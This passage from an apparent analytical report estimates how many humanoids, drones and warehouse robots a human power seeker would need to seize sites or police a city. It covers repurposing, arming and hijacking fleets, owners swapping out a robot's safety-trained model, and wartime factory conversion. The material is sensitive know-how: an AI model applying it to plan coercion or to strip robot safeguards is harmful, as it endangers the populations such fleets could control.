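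Unitree, which also sells robot dogs, made a profit of 387 million yuan (about $58 million) on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. That profit is less than the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

Investors have supplied far more money than customers. They put 33.3 billion yuan, about $5 billion, into embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Financing Momentum Cools in Second Half* (2026). That total includes more than humanoids, but it is about ten times the revenue from worldwide humanoid sales in all of 2025.

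Monthly investment also fell, from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Chinese regulators reportedly now prefer companies to show recurring revenue, smaller losses or real innovation before listing on a stock exchange, according to Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026).

Demand for humanoids as workers is therefore unproven. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, argues that makers have shown they can build humanoids at scale, and now have to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that scale. If they fail, humanoids won't provide the profitable business that the argument assumes. A power seeker with other income could keep building them without buyers, but would struggle to explain the unsold stock to shareholders.

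### Drones and warehouse robots

Demand for drones and warehouse robots is much better established, and the fleets are far larger. American owners had registered roughly 400,000 commercial drones with the Federal Aviation Administration by 2025. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. Most commercial drones are used for crop spraying, surveying or filming, and only a small share deliver parcels. Ownership is spread across many farmers, surveyors and film crews.

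Ownership of warehouse robots is more concentrated. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot across more than 300 sites. It uses these robots to cut its own costs and has no sales revenue from them to report. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 100,000 sales of professional transport and logistics robots worldwide in 2024.

One company already owns and runs a fleet of a million robots. Hardly anyone regards it as a military threat, because most of the robots are low, wheeled machines that move shelves, carts or packages around a warehouse and would be useless outside.

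### Seizing sites, policing a population, fighting an army

Seizing a few important sites for a day or two is the easiest of the three coercive tasks. Davidson and colleagues write that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions where those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between 300 and 1,000 soldiers, so three mid-sized ones might have 1,800 in total.

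If half of a company's robots work at any moment and half of those obey the power seeker, replacing 1,800 soldiers one for one would take 7,200 robots. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, and Unitree had built around 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Under these assumptions, either company has built more than enough.

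But humanoids would be unarmed, and an army would have less reason to stand aside for them than for fellow soldiers. They would also have to be in the right city. The largest single group that Modern Robotics & A.I. mentions is the roughly 1,000 humanoids that AgiBot expects to have at a theme park operator by the end of the year.

Policing a population takes many more people, for much longer. The best-known rule of thumb comes from James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American think tank RAND, who compared the number of soldiers and police in past operations with the size of the population. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he noted that the United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in ordinary times. In Malaya in the 1950s and later in Northern Ireland, where the authorities faced armed rebels, there were about 20 security personnel per 1,000. The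 US Army and Marine Corps cited 20 per 1,000 in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual as a figure many considered the minimum.

Later research gives this number little support. In *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman examined 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. Forces with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but he found no reliable threshold for success, at 20 per 1,000 or any other ratio. One difficulty is that governments send more troops to the worst conflicts, so a large force may indicate a severe conflict as well as help to end it.

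A ratio of 20 per 1,000 might be too high or too low for a coup. A power seeker who captured a functioning government might inherit a police force that kept working, and so need few guards of his own. He might also face a general strike, and no number of guards can make people do their jobs well. The ratio is still a reasonable starting point for a population that resists.

No such ratio exists for fighting an army, because so much depends on the weapons. A simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows why. It assumes that every fighter can aim at any fighter on the other side, so a side's strength is its effectiveness per fighter multiplied by the square of its numbers.

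Suppose 10,000 soldiers face a force of armed robots, and each soldier disables robots 25 times as fast as each robot disables soldiers. An even fight would take 50,000 robots, five times the number of soldiers, because the model squares numbers when calculating a force's strength. If only a quarter of the fleet were both working and obedient, the power seeker would need 200,000. No number of unarmed robots would be enough if they could not hurt soldiers. Real battles fit the model only loosely, and it leaves out artillery, aircraft and radio jamming, most of which would favour the army.

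### Robots for a city of one million

The policing task is the easiest to turn into a number. Take a city of one million people and assume the following:

1. The city needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, or 20,000 in all.
2. A third of them are at their posts at any moment, because people work in shifts. That makes about 6,700 posts.
3. One robot can do the work of one guard at a post.
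4. A robot is available half the time, and spends the rest charging or under repair.
5. The power seeker can command half the fleet. The rest belongs to customers who have disconnected it, sits in the wrong place or fails to respond.

Only a quarter of the fleet is then available and under command, so filling 6,700 posts takes about 26,700 robots. That is about 70 per cent of the humanoids that makers shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, and more than any one company has built. Unitree plans a factory that could make 75,000 humanoids a year, or 26,700 in a little over four months.

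A rich power seeker could also try to buy them. Unitree's G1, one of the best-selling humanoids, costs $13,500 before tax and shipping, so 26,700 would cost about $360 million. But the order would be several times Unitree's entire sales for 2025, and the buyer would still depend on Unitree for software and spare parts.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only the assumption listed in its first column. The last column shows how many people a fleet of one million robots could police under that row's assumptions.

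| Assumption | Robots needed for a city of one million | People a fleet of one million could police |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 26,700 | 37.5 million |
| 2.3 personnel per 1,000, as in ordinary American policing | 3,100 | 326 million |
| 40 personnel per 1,000 | 53,300 | 18.8 million |
| A fifth of personnel at their posts, to allow for leave and days off | 16,000 | 62.5 million |
| The power seeker commands a tenth of the fleet | 133,000 | 7.5 million |
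| Five robots do the work of one guard | 133,000 | 7.5 million |
| The power seeker commands a tenth, and five robots do the work of one guard | 667,000 | 1.5 million |

The number of robots needed to control a population depends most on the public's attitude. Controlling a population that accepts the new government takes about a ninth as many robots as controlling one that resists it, a bigger difference than most improvements in the robots would make.

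The third assumption, that one robot equals one guard, overstates what robots can do today. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and 35 kilograms, so an adult could knock it over or carry it away. A guard has to tell a protester from a passer-by, decide when to use force, and detain people who struggle. The Optimus robots in Tesla's factories do set tasks under supervision, and Lambert reports that they have fragile hands and cannot yet handle general tasks.

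Robots have some advantages over human guards. They don't get tired, sympathise with a crowd or stop working if they aren't paid, and each one can record everything in front of it. People might also obey a weak robot if they believed it could call in stronger forces. This would make the robot more useful than its strength suggests, but only while the power seeker had stronger forces to send. Without that backup, even the assumption that five humanoids could replace one guard may be optimistic at the moment.

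### A fleet of one million

Under the original assumptions, a power seeker with a million humanoids could police 37.5 million people, roughly the population of Poland. Under the harshest assumptions in the table, the same fleet could still police a city of 1.5 million. A coup usually depends on controlling the capital, so a fleet that size could matter even if most of the robots failed to respond.

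Forecasters expect the world to have that many humanoids in a few years. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 that year from China alone, according to an article the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) posted. Fortune reports that the research firm Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s.

Humanoid shipments would have to grow by about 70 per cent a year to rise from TechNode's forecast of 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030. If they grew steadily at that rate, makers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids over the five years. A company with AgiBot's market share in the first half of 2026, about 43 per cent, would have made nearly half a million of them, though many of the older ones would have broken down or gone out of use by the end of 2030.

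These forecasts assume that customers will find enough useful work for the robots, which nobody has yet shown. Fleets will probably stay small if humanoids remain as limited as they are now, but the advances that would make them more useful would also make them better guards. A humanoid that could clear tables in a crowded restaurant without help would have to see, move and react to people far better than one that performs a programmed dance. If the forecasts come true, the number of robots needed to do one guard's work will probably fall as the fleets grow.

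In 2026 there are too few humanoid robots to supply much force, except perhaps to seize a few sites, and then only if the army stands aside. By about 2030 there could be enough to police a large city. Fighting an army would depend far more on weapons than on the number of robots.

### What each machine counts for

The same calculation gives an absurd answer for Amazon because it counts every robot as a guard. Amazon has a million robots and can command nearly all of them. Under the original assumptions, the full fleet could police 75 million people. But a robot that moves shelves cannot stand at a post outside the warehouse, so it should count as zero guards. It could still pack and move supplies for a force that did the coercing, which would free some people for other work.

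An ordinary delivery drone cannot hold a doorway or detain anyone, and its battery usually lasts well under an hour. But it can watch a street, follow a person, and fly over walls and barricades that stop a robot on the ground. A police force with drones might therefore need fewer guards, but it would still need some. Against an army, an armed drone could be much more useful than a humanoid because it can attack from a distance.

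Of the three machines, a humanoid comes closest to a human guard because it can stand at a gate, open a door or climb stairs. It is also the most complicated and the least proven. Much of the large figure for a future fleet depends on improvements in humanoid software that may not happen.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 machines: 80,000 warehouse robots, 15,000 delivery drones and 5,000 humanoids. If the warehouse robots and drones cannot fill guard posts, and five humanoids equal one guard, the fleet is worth 1,000 guards. If a quarter of the humanoids are available and under command, they can fill 250 posts, enough at Quinlivan's ratio for a town of 37,500 people. Under the same assumptions, a company with only 26,700 machines, all of them humanoids, could police about 200,000 people. If a legal limit were based only on the number of machines, the first company would be rated nearly four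 times as dangerous as the second.

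## Repurposing robots and drones already in service

A count of guard posts assumes that somebody has already turned the robots into guards. RethinkX allows an afternoon for this, but that covers only the software. Converting a fleet also requires work that cannot be done remotely.

A power seeker needs access to the machines, software for the new task, and communications that withstand government interference. The machines also need charging and repair away from their usual work sites. Some tasks require a payload, meaning anything a machine carries, from a loudspeaker to a weapon. Different teams can work on these requirements at the same time, so the conversion takes about as long as the slowest requirement.

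### What a conversion requires

Access depends partly on where the robots are. A manufacturer with the right to update a customer's robot can send it new software in seconds, but the robot is still on the customer's premises. Driverless taxis are the easiest to gather because they can drive themselves. Most humanoids would have to travel by lorry. If a lorry holds 60, the 7,200 humanoids that might stand in for three battalions would fill 120 lorries. A company with its own depots could perhaps move them in a day or two, but customers would notice that their robots were missing.

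Software takes much longer to develop than to send. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a robot-control model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, described as the company's most capable of its kind. DeepMind tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model's performance, and that nearly all of the gain remained on the real line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026).

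One narrow factory job took a few weeks. The usual method is to operate the robot remotely through the same task hundreds of times and then train a model on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A guard's job would be harder to rehearse than sorting brackets, because a guard has to deal with people who may resist.

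But the trainers have to succeed only once, because they can then copy the software to every robot of the same model. They can also do the training in a laboratory before anyone outside the company knows. RethinkX's estimate of an afternoon is fair for the time between sending the software and using it, but the weeks of work before that might give the government no warning.

Equipping a robot takes no time if its existing camera and speaker are enough. Arming it takes much more work, because someone has to obtain a weapon, fit it to the robot and test that the two work together, then repeat the fitting for every robot in the fleet. A company would also need a supply of weapons or explosives, which is mainly a manufacturing problem.

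A government can attack civilian robots' communications more easily than the robots themselves. Many of these robots use mobile networks, which a government can order operators to shut down. During 2025 Russian authorities repeatedly cut off mobile internet in many regions, saying that this would hinder Ukrainian drones. The cuts also disrupted card payments and taxi apps. A government that shut down networks in its own capital would cause similar disruption, but it might well accept that during a coup.

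How badly a shutdown would affect robots depends on where their software runs. The largest AI models run in data centres, and a robot that relies on one would lose it when the connection failed. These models are also slow. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Claude plays robotics* that a model would have to send about 83 commands a second to control a legged robot's joints directly. The models they tested at Anthropic sent one every few seconds. A separate, faster controller usually keeps the robot on its feet while the large model decides where it should go. A robot that lost its connection might therefore stay upright but receive no further directions.

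Charging and repair matter more the longer an operation lasts. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours and wheeled robots for 10 to 20, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). Unitree's G1 humanoid also runs for about two hours, on a battery that holds less than half a kilowatt-hour. Filling the 6,700 guard posts in the earlier example with G1s would take only about 1.4 megawatts, roughly what 1,000 American homes use. But the chargers, spare parts and technicians are at factories and customers' sites. A force could occupy a building for one evening without them, but it would need them to enforce a curfew for a month.

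### Watching, blocking and withdrawing a service

Robots can coerce people without carrying weapons. They can watch people, block their way or stop doing work that people rely on. These uses need no payload and little new software.

Delivery robots and driverless cars already film the streets they travel on. In 2023 Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Los Angeles, gave the police footage from a robot that two men had tried to steal. A power seeker could collect such footage from a whole fleet and use software to search it for particular people, but would still need a force that could act on the results.

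Machines can also block a road by stopping in it. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up traffic. A company acting deliberately could block the roads around a parliament more thoroughly, and would only need to command its vehicles to drive there and stop.

The blockade might not last long. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set fire to several Waymo cars, and the company stopped serving the area. An army could push the cars aside with heavy vehicles. But a few hours' delay could help plotters trying to convince the rest of the army that they have won.

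Withdrawing a service is even quicker. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya. The dealer locked the machines remotely, so they would not start when they arrived. A company whose robots stocked a country's shops and hospitals could threaten to shut the robots down remotely too.

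This threat would become stronger as people came to depend on the robots. Vermeer and colleagues note that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to do it after an attack on infrastructure. In 2026 most customers could still go back to human workers, at some cost. The company would also lose its income while the robots were idle, and the government would have a strong reason to take it over.

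### Commercial drones in Iraq and Ukraine

Drones provide the best evidence that people can turn civilian machines into weapons. In August 2014, Islamic State published video shot from a drone over a Syrian air base. The group's first known killing by drone came about two years later, in October 2016, when a drone carrying explosives killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq.

The Islamic State's use of drones then expanded quickly. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special operations forces, later described a day during the battle for Mosul when the group flew about 70 drones over 24 hours, with 12 overhead at one point. He said the Iraqi advance nearly came to a halt that day.

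The manufacturer DJI responded in 2017 by using its software to stop its drones from flying over much of Iraq and Syria. But Islamic State had combined commercial drones with free, open-source software, partly to get around no-fly zones, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026). Iraqi forces and their allies also jammed the drones' radio links and attacked the workshops. The drones slowed these much stronger forces, but they still retook Mosul in July 2017.

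An attack in Venezuela came closer to what a power seeker might attempt. In August 2018, two commercial drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. The explosions injured several soldiers but not Maduro, and his government stayed in power. Even if the attackers had killed him, they would not have gained control of the state unless they had allies ready to take over.

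Ukraine adapted commercial drones on a far larger scale. Volunteers had been working on them since 2014, and when Russia launched its full invasion in February 2022, soldiers used unmodified models to look for targets. Arming the drones required modifying them, which local workshops did a few at a time and a whole industry did later.

About 90 per cent of the drones that Ukraine used in the first months of the war were destroyed, and a small drone with four rotors lasted about three flights on average, according to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Meatgrinder* (2023), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones a month.

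Jamming was a major cause. Both armies responded with drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and with drones that steer themselves to the target. Vision of Humanity reports that one Ukrainian type can continue an attack after it loses radio contact and satellite navigation. These drones are mostly new designs, so they would not help the owner of an ordinary delivery fleet.

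Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of the attack drones that Ukrainian pilots steer through video goggles failed to reach their targets. They also attributed to small drones 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine had damaged or destroyed. The drones can do this much damage despite their failure rate because they are cheap and Ukraine made nearly five million in 2025.

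A power seeker who relied on an existing fleet could not replace his losses like this. At Ukraine's 2023 rate of loss, the company in the earlier example would lose all 15,000 of its delivery drones in six weeks. But six weeks is a long time in a coup. A capital city in peacetime also has far less jamming equipment than the front line in Ukraine, so the first day's losses might be low.

### Wheeled robots and armed robot dogs

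Ukraine also uses ground robots, which carried out a record 66,000 missions in the first half of 2026, or about 360 a day, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). Robert Tollast, a land warfare specialist whom CNN interviewed for RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, said the robots regularly save soldiers' lives by evacuating the wounded, clearing mines and bringing supplies. He thought they would struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to sending tanks without infantry.

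Robots and drones can occasionally take territory. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* reports that, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, ground robots and drones captured an enemy position without infantry and the Russians there surrendered. That was a planned military operation, and human operators, artillery and infantry were presumably nearby in case the robots failed.

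Most of these robots are purpose-built, so we can infer little from their record about the wheeled robots that companies already own. Rivière and Denain describe an Amazon model that carries up to 400 kilograms but moves at about four kilometres an hour and stays on a single warehouse floor. Sidewalk delivery robots reach about seven kilometres an hour and sometimes get stuck in the middle of the road. Wheeled robots in general have trouble with slopes and rough ground.

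Four-legged robots can cross rougher ground, and armies have armed them. RethinkX, citing Military.com, reports that China's army showed a robot dog with a rifle during a 2024 exercise in Cambodia. The US Marine Corps has tested four-legged robots with an anti-tank rocket launcher and with remote weapon systems, which let a person aim and fire from a distance. Several armies have modified Unitree's commercial robots, though the company says it did not authorise this and does not support lethal use.

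Unitree was one of six robot companies that pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. The armies' modifications show that a manufacturer's policy can do little to stop a customer who has the robot, a weapon and good engineers from arming it, but they don't show that a company could arm a fleet quickly. A few machines at an exercise, with trained operators standing by, avoid most of the problems that a thousand machines would have in a hostile city.

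The software is also unreliable without a human operator. Berman and colleagues had general-purpose AI models steer a simulated robot dog through a controller that could already make it walk. The best model scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks, such as finding an object or getting through a maze. Scores would probably be higher now, because the models released in the autumn of 2026 were much better at controlling robots.

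### Humanoids on trial in Ukraine

Military trials of humanoids have been tiny. The American startup Foundation Future Industries gave Ukraine two of its Phantom MK-1 robots in 2026 to test in reconnaissance and in moving supplies away from combat, according to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026). Nearly all public detail about the trials comes from the company.

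In trials, Foundation's humanoid robots ran out of battery too soon, had problems with damp and dust, and could not carry heavy loads. The trials also showed that robots in the field need stronger joints and the ability to get up after a fall. Denník Štandard's *US startup tests humanoid robots for military use in Ukraine* reports that the version tested was not ready for large-scale use. Foundation designs its robots for outdoor and military work, so a humanoid designed for a dry, level warehouse would probably do worse.

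In November, Foundation presented a second version, which it says can carry 91 kilograms and work in rain. The company plans to begin early production at the start of 2027, but it ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late. It has $24 million in American government contracts.

Progress towards armed humanoids is slower than some of the publicity suggests. According to Futurism's *Colonel Roboto*, a Time reporter who visited Foundation in February saw that its MK-1 could hold pistols, shotguns and a dummy rifle. Politis' *Robot Soldiers?* reports that the company's research for the US military concerns handling weapons rather than firing them. Its chief executive hopes to start testing armed versions in 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

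Even an army that wanted armed robots might not choose humanoids. In The Public's *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that the technology that has done best in the war is the kind factories can make quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, whereas humanoids are complex and expensive. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, also expects simpler wheeled machines to do better for now. The expense would matter less to a power seeker who already owned 20,000 humanoids, since he would have already paid for them.

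### What humanoids could do in late 2026

In the most relevant civilian test, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose AI models control of a simulated G1 robot in ten household and light industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten attempts in rooms it had not seen, with different lighting and layouts.

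The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model walked the robot to its destination on every attempt at the navigation task. Astra also fitted a part onto a moving cart every time. But across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

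Much of a guard's work is closer to the tasks the models did well. A robot that can walk to a post, look around and report what it sees could already do the routine part of the job. But none of the ten tasks involved a person who wanted the robot to fail, and handling such people is the part of guarding that matters most in a coup.

The practice sessions are good evidence for RethinkX's view. After five attempts at each task, Astra succeeded most of the time in unfamiliar rooms, with no new training of the model. In February, Rivière and Denain had called the transfer of skills to new places and objects the main bottleneck in robotics. If Astra's results carry over to real robots, developing software for a simple task could take hours instead of weeks.

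The models do less well on real robots but are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested Astra on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, 30 times each. Its average success rate was 41.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for the previous version two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Astra was the first model to unfold a T-shirt in this test, after 143 failed attempts by other models.

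Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in another test on real robots. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that the best model a year from now would finish nine in ten of these tasks if progress continued at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

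Computing for all 6,700 guard posts would cost about $37 million a day at $115 per post per half-hour. Standing at a door should need much less computing than this assumes, and a power seeker with his own data centres would not pay the retail price. But he would have to keep those data centres running and connected during the coup.

DeepMind's bracket-sorting robot is much more reliable. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), although DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts it made, how long they took or whether the robot kept up with the line. If a robot guard had to get 50 actions right during a shift and each had a 96 per cent chance of success, the chance of a shift without a mistake would be 13 per cent. Most warehouse mistakes are easy to put right, but a guard that lets the wrong person through a door may not be able to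 correct the mistake.

### Hijackers and owners

Vermeer and colleagues warn that robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, meaning robots that are hijacked rather than robots obeying their owner. They describe an insider threat, in which people let a robot into a home, office or port and someone else then takes control of it. An attacker who found a weakness common to many robots could command all of them at once.

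In the main example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack fuel storage around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity.

Besides a software update, the example requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper describes as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and explosives, which somebody would have to obtain and load. Vermeer and colleagues noted that experts disagreed on when AGI would arrive. An update alone could make vehicles block a road or crash, and large drones could do damage by falling on a crowd. So the phrase is most accurate for machines that are already heavy or fast enough to be dangerous.

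An owner who turned his own robots against a government would have an easier start than a hijacker, because he would not have to break in and could rehearse with a few robots first. He could also remove safeguards. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of the disguised harmful requests in a new DeepMind test for robots, compared with 82 per cent for an older model. This resistance would help against an outsider who tried to trick a robot into hurting someone, but an owner could install a different model.

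A hijacker could also use robots from several manufacturers, and nobody would find any preparations at those companies. He might need the robots for only an hour, in which case he would not have to charge or repair them. The paper is therefore better evidence for the danger of sudden disruption than for a lasting seizure of power.

### How long each kind of fleet would take

Drones could begin watching people within hours. Arming a large fleet would probably take weeks or months, even for a company that already had the weapons, because workers would have to modify and test thousands of machines. Islamic State took two years to arm commercial drones, but it would take less time now that so many others have done it. Armed commercial drones could be very dangerous in the first days of a coup, but they could not hold the buildings they attacked, and an army would learn to stop many of them.

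Driverless cars could block roads in less than an hour if their owner controlled them, and any robot fleet could stop work in minutes. Turning existing wheeled robots into a fighting force is much less realistic. Most warehouse robots cannot leave the building, and those that can would be more useful for carrying supplies than for fighting.

Within a few days or weeks, humanoids could probably be standing at doors and reporting what they saw, if nobody resisted them. In 2026 no software update would make most of them competent guards against a hostile crowd, and armed humanoids are barely at the testing stage. But if robot-control software keeps improving as it has since September, humanoids that companies bought for simple work could learn much harder tasks by the end of 2027. An update would not give them longer-lasting batteries, stronger joints or protection from rain, so a power seeker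 who needed those would have to build new robots.

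## Switching factories to military production

If the robots already in service are too weak, too fragile or unarmed, a power seeker has to make new ones in factories set up to make something else. RethinkX cites the American car plants of the Second World War as proof that factories can switch to military production. Those plants' military output was enormous, but most needed a year or more to reach it.

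A factory may finish its first weapon within months but need another year or two before it makes many. The first one mainly shows that the design and the tools work. A power seeker would have to wait until he had enough weapons for the job, sometime between the first unit and full output.

### What has to change in a factory

The French carmaker Renault is preparing to build a loitering munition called Toutatis for the defence company Thales. This type of drone circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Guillaume and Loeve (2026) report in *Renault teams up with Thales to boost France’s drone production* that Thales makes about 100 Toutatis drones a year and that Renault plans to make 1,000 a month, starting as early as 2027.

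The first job is to redesign the product for mass production. Before the deal, six defence companies let Renault take their drones apart. Its engineers counted 200 screws for a metre of wingspan, according to Blick's *Renault va produire des drones-kamikazes moins chers* (2026). A former car-parts executive told AFP that a screw takes four seconds to fasten and a clip half a second. At that rate, 200 screws take more than 13 minutes, while Renault's van plant at Batilly finishes a vehicle every 90 seconds. Renault also persuaded Thales to replace carbon fibre with plastic, since the drone flies for only a few minutes.

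The new design then needs tools. Thales printed Toutatis parts on 3D printers, which are slow but can quickly switch to a different part. Renault will use injection moulding, which forces molten plastic into a steel mould. This makes parts quickly, but someone has to cut the mould first, and cut another if the design changes.

Each new part also needs a supplier, and the workers have to learn the new job. The manufacturer must then test both the weapon and the production line, because a design that works when engineers build ten by hand may fail when a line builds thousands. Thales will supply the munitions technology and secure communications links for Toutatis, as AFP's *Renault to produce military drone with Thales* (2026) explains, and Renault will not make the explosive part.

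### Willow Run and the American car industry

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, is the most famous example. In February 1941 the US Army Air Corps sent Ford letters of intent for the B-24, a four-engined bomber. According to a published *Chronology* of the plant, Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941 and finished its first B-24 on 10 September 1942, nearly 17 months later. Output peaked in March 1944, almost three years after the ground-breaking, at one bomber every 63 minutes.

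Consolidated Aircraft had designed the B-24 and was already building it in California when Ford took on production. According to Sherman in the Belleville Area Independent, Ford sent hundreds of design experts there to work out what tools it needed, while nearly 1,000 people designed the most important ones. They divided the bomber into 69 large subassemblies. Each aircraft had more than a million parts, held together by 400,000 rivets.

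The Air Corps kept changing the bomber's design, however, issuing eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. Later changes sometimes stopped production. The Henry Ford museum's *B-24 Bomber Wing Assembly, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant, 1944* says that a standardised assembly line was poorly suited to such changes. Ford also shaped the metal with hard steel dies instead of the usual soft ones. Hard dies were precise and lasted longer, but these advantages were useful only if the part stayed the same.

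Finding workers was another problem. The plant had 22,435 employees in June 1942 and 42,506 a year later, far more than the area could house. In August 1942 the state police evicted workers who were camping near the plant in unsanitary conditions. Ford agreed in April 1943 to pass some of the work to other manufacturers. That August, the Army Air Forces confronted the company about repeatedly missing production schedules.

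Ford's Willow Run plant reached full speed only in the spring of 1944. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* reports that employees completed 453 bombers in 468 working hours that April. Yet by June the plant had a third fewer workers than at its employment peak. Ford had apparently spent much of the previous two years learning how to build the aircraft, and extra workers had not made up for its inexperience.

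Willow Run was a new building, so it is weak evidence about switching an existing line. In January 1942 General Motors formed a division, Eastern Aircraft, to build naval aircraft for the manufacturer Grumman in five existing car plants near the east coast. Grumman supplied finished designs and sample aircraft that GM's engineers could take apart. The first fighter flew at the end of August 1942, about seven months after the division was formed, and large numbers followed in 1943.

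Chrysler made tanks in a new plant that the government paid for. It signed a contract in August 1940 and finished its first tank eight months later, in April 1941. Its monthly output peaked at about 900 tanks in December 1942, more than two years after it signed the contract.

### Britain's shadow factories

Britain tried to save time by building the factories before the war. In 1935 the government began planning extra aircraft plants that car companies would manage. It called them shadow factories because each would stand in the shadow of an established business, and they were mostly not secret. They are one of the clearest historical cases of a government deliberately creating latent capacity.

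The largest was at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. Work on the site began in July 1938 under Lord Nuffield, who owned Morris Motors. The factory was to make the Spitfire fighter, which had first flown in 1936, so the design was settled enough to order in bulk. By May 1940, the factory had not finished any Spitfires.

The government then put Vickers, the parent company of the Spitfire's designer, in charge of Castle Bromwich. The factory delivered ten Spitfires in June 1940 and 56 in September. It eventually made up to 320 a month and produced more than half of all Spitfires.

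Because work began in peacetime, Britain had a building, machine tools and part of a workforce by the time it needed them. But the managers were experienced with cars, whose designs they could freeze for a year, and they underestimated how different a fighter would be. The factory might have started production much sooner if the company that knew the aircraft had been in charge from 1938. A drone company might avoid this mistake because it would already know its own aircraft.

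### Ventilators in 2020

When the covid pandemic began, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. In mid-March 2020, General Motors started working with a small manufacturer, Ventec, and converted part of an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. It delivered the first ventilators about a month later. By the end of August it had made the 30,000 the federal government had ordered, for $489 million.

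Ford made 50,000 of a simpler model, designed by another small company, and finished at about the same time. It had aimed to finish in early July.

Both carmakers copied ventilators that regulators had already cleared. Ventec was already building a few hundred a month, and GM's purchasing staff had to find suppliers who could provide the same parts in much larger quantities. In Britain, the engineering company Dyson designed a ventilator from scratch. The government ordered 10,000 but then decided it did not need them, and no patient used one.

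A ventilator has hundreds of parts, which makes it far closer to a small drone than to a bomber. The case suggests that a capable manufacturer can go from making none to making thousands of moderately complicated machines in a few months, if somebody else has finished the design. The ventilators' purpose also helped, because workers volunteered, suppliers put the orders first, and the authorities sped up approvals. Suppliers seem very unlikely to give a private army's orders the same priority.

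### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Ministry data reported by Interfax-Ukraine put Ukraine's drone production at 1,200 in 2022, the lowest estimate for that year, and 1.7 million in 2024, an increase of more than 1,400 times. The data leave out drones that charities, city councils and military units ordered for themselves. Because volunteers supplied many of the drones in the first year of the war, the true growth was probably smaller, though still very large. For 2023, Martins gives a range of 200,000 to 500,000 in *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry*.

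Some of the higher figures confuse factories' output with their capacity. *Drone industry in Ukraine has taken shape, time to muscle up* reports four million drones by the end of 2024. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, Zelenskyy said in February 2025 that Ukraine could produce four million a year, so the first figure probably measures capacity too. Komersant's *Ukrainian drone industry* notes that there are no official production statistics.

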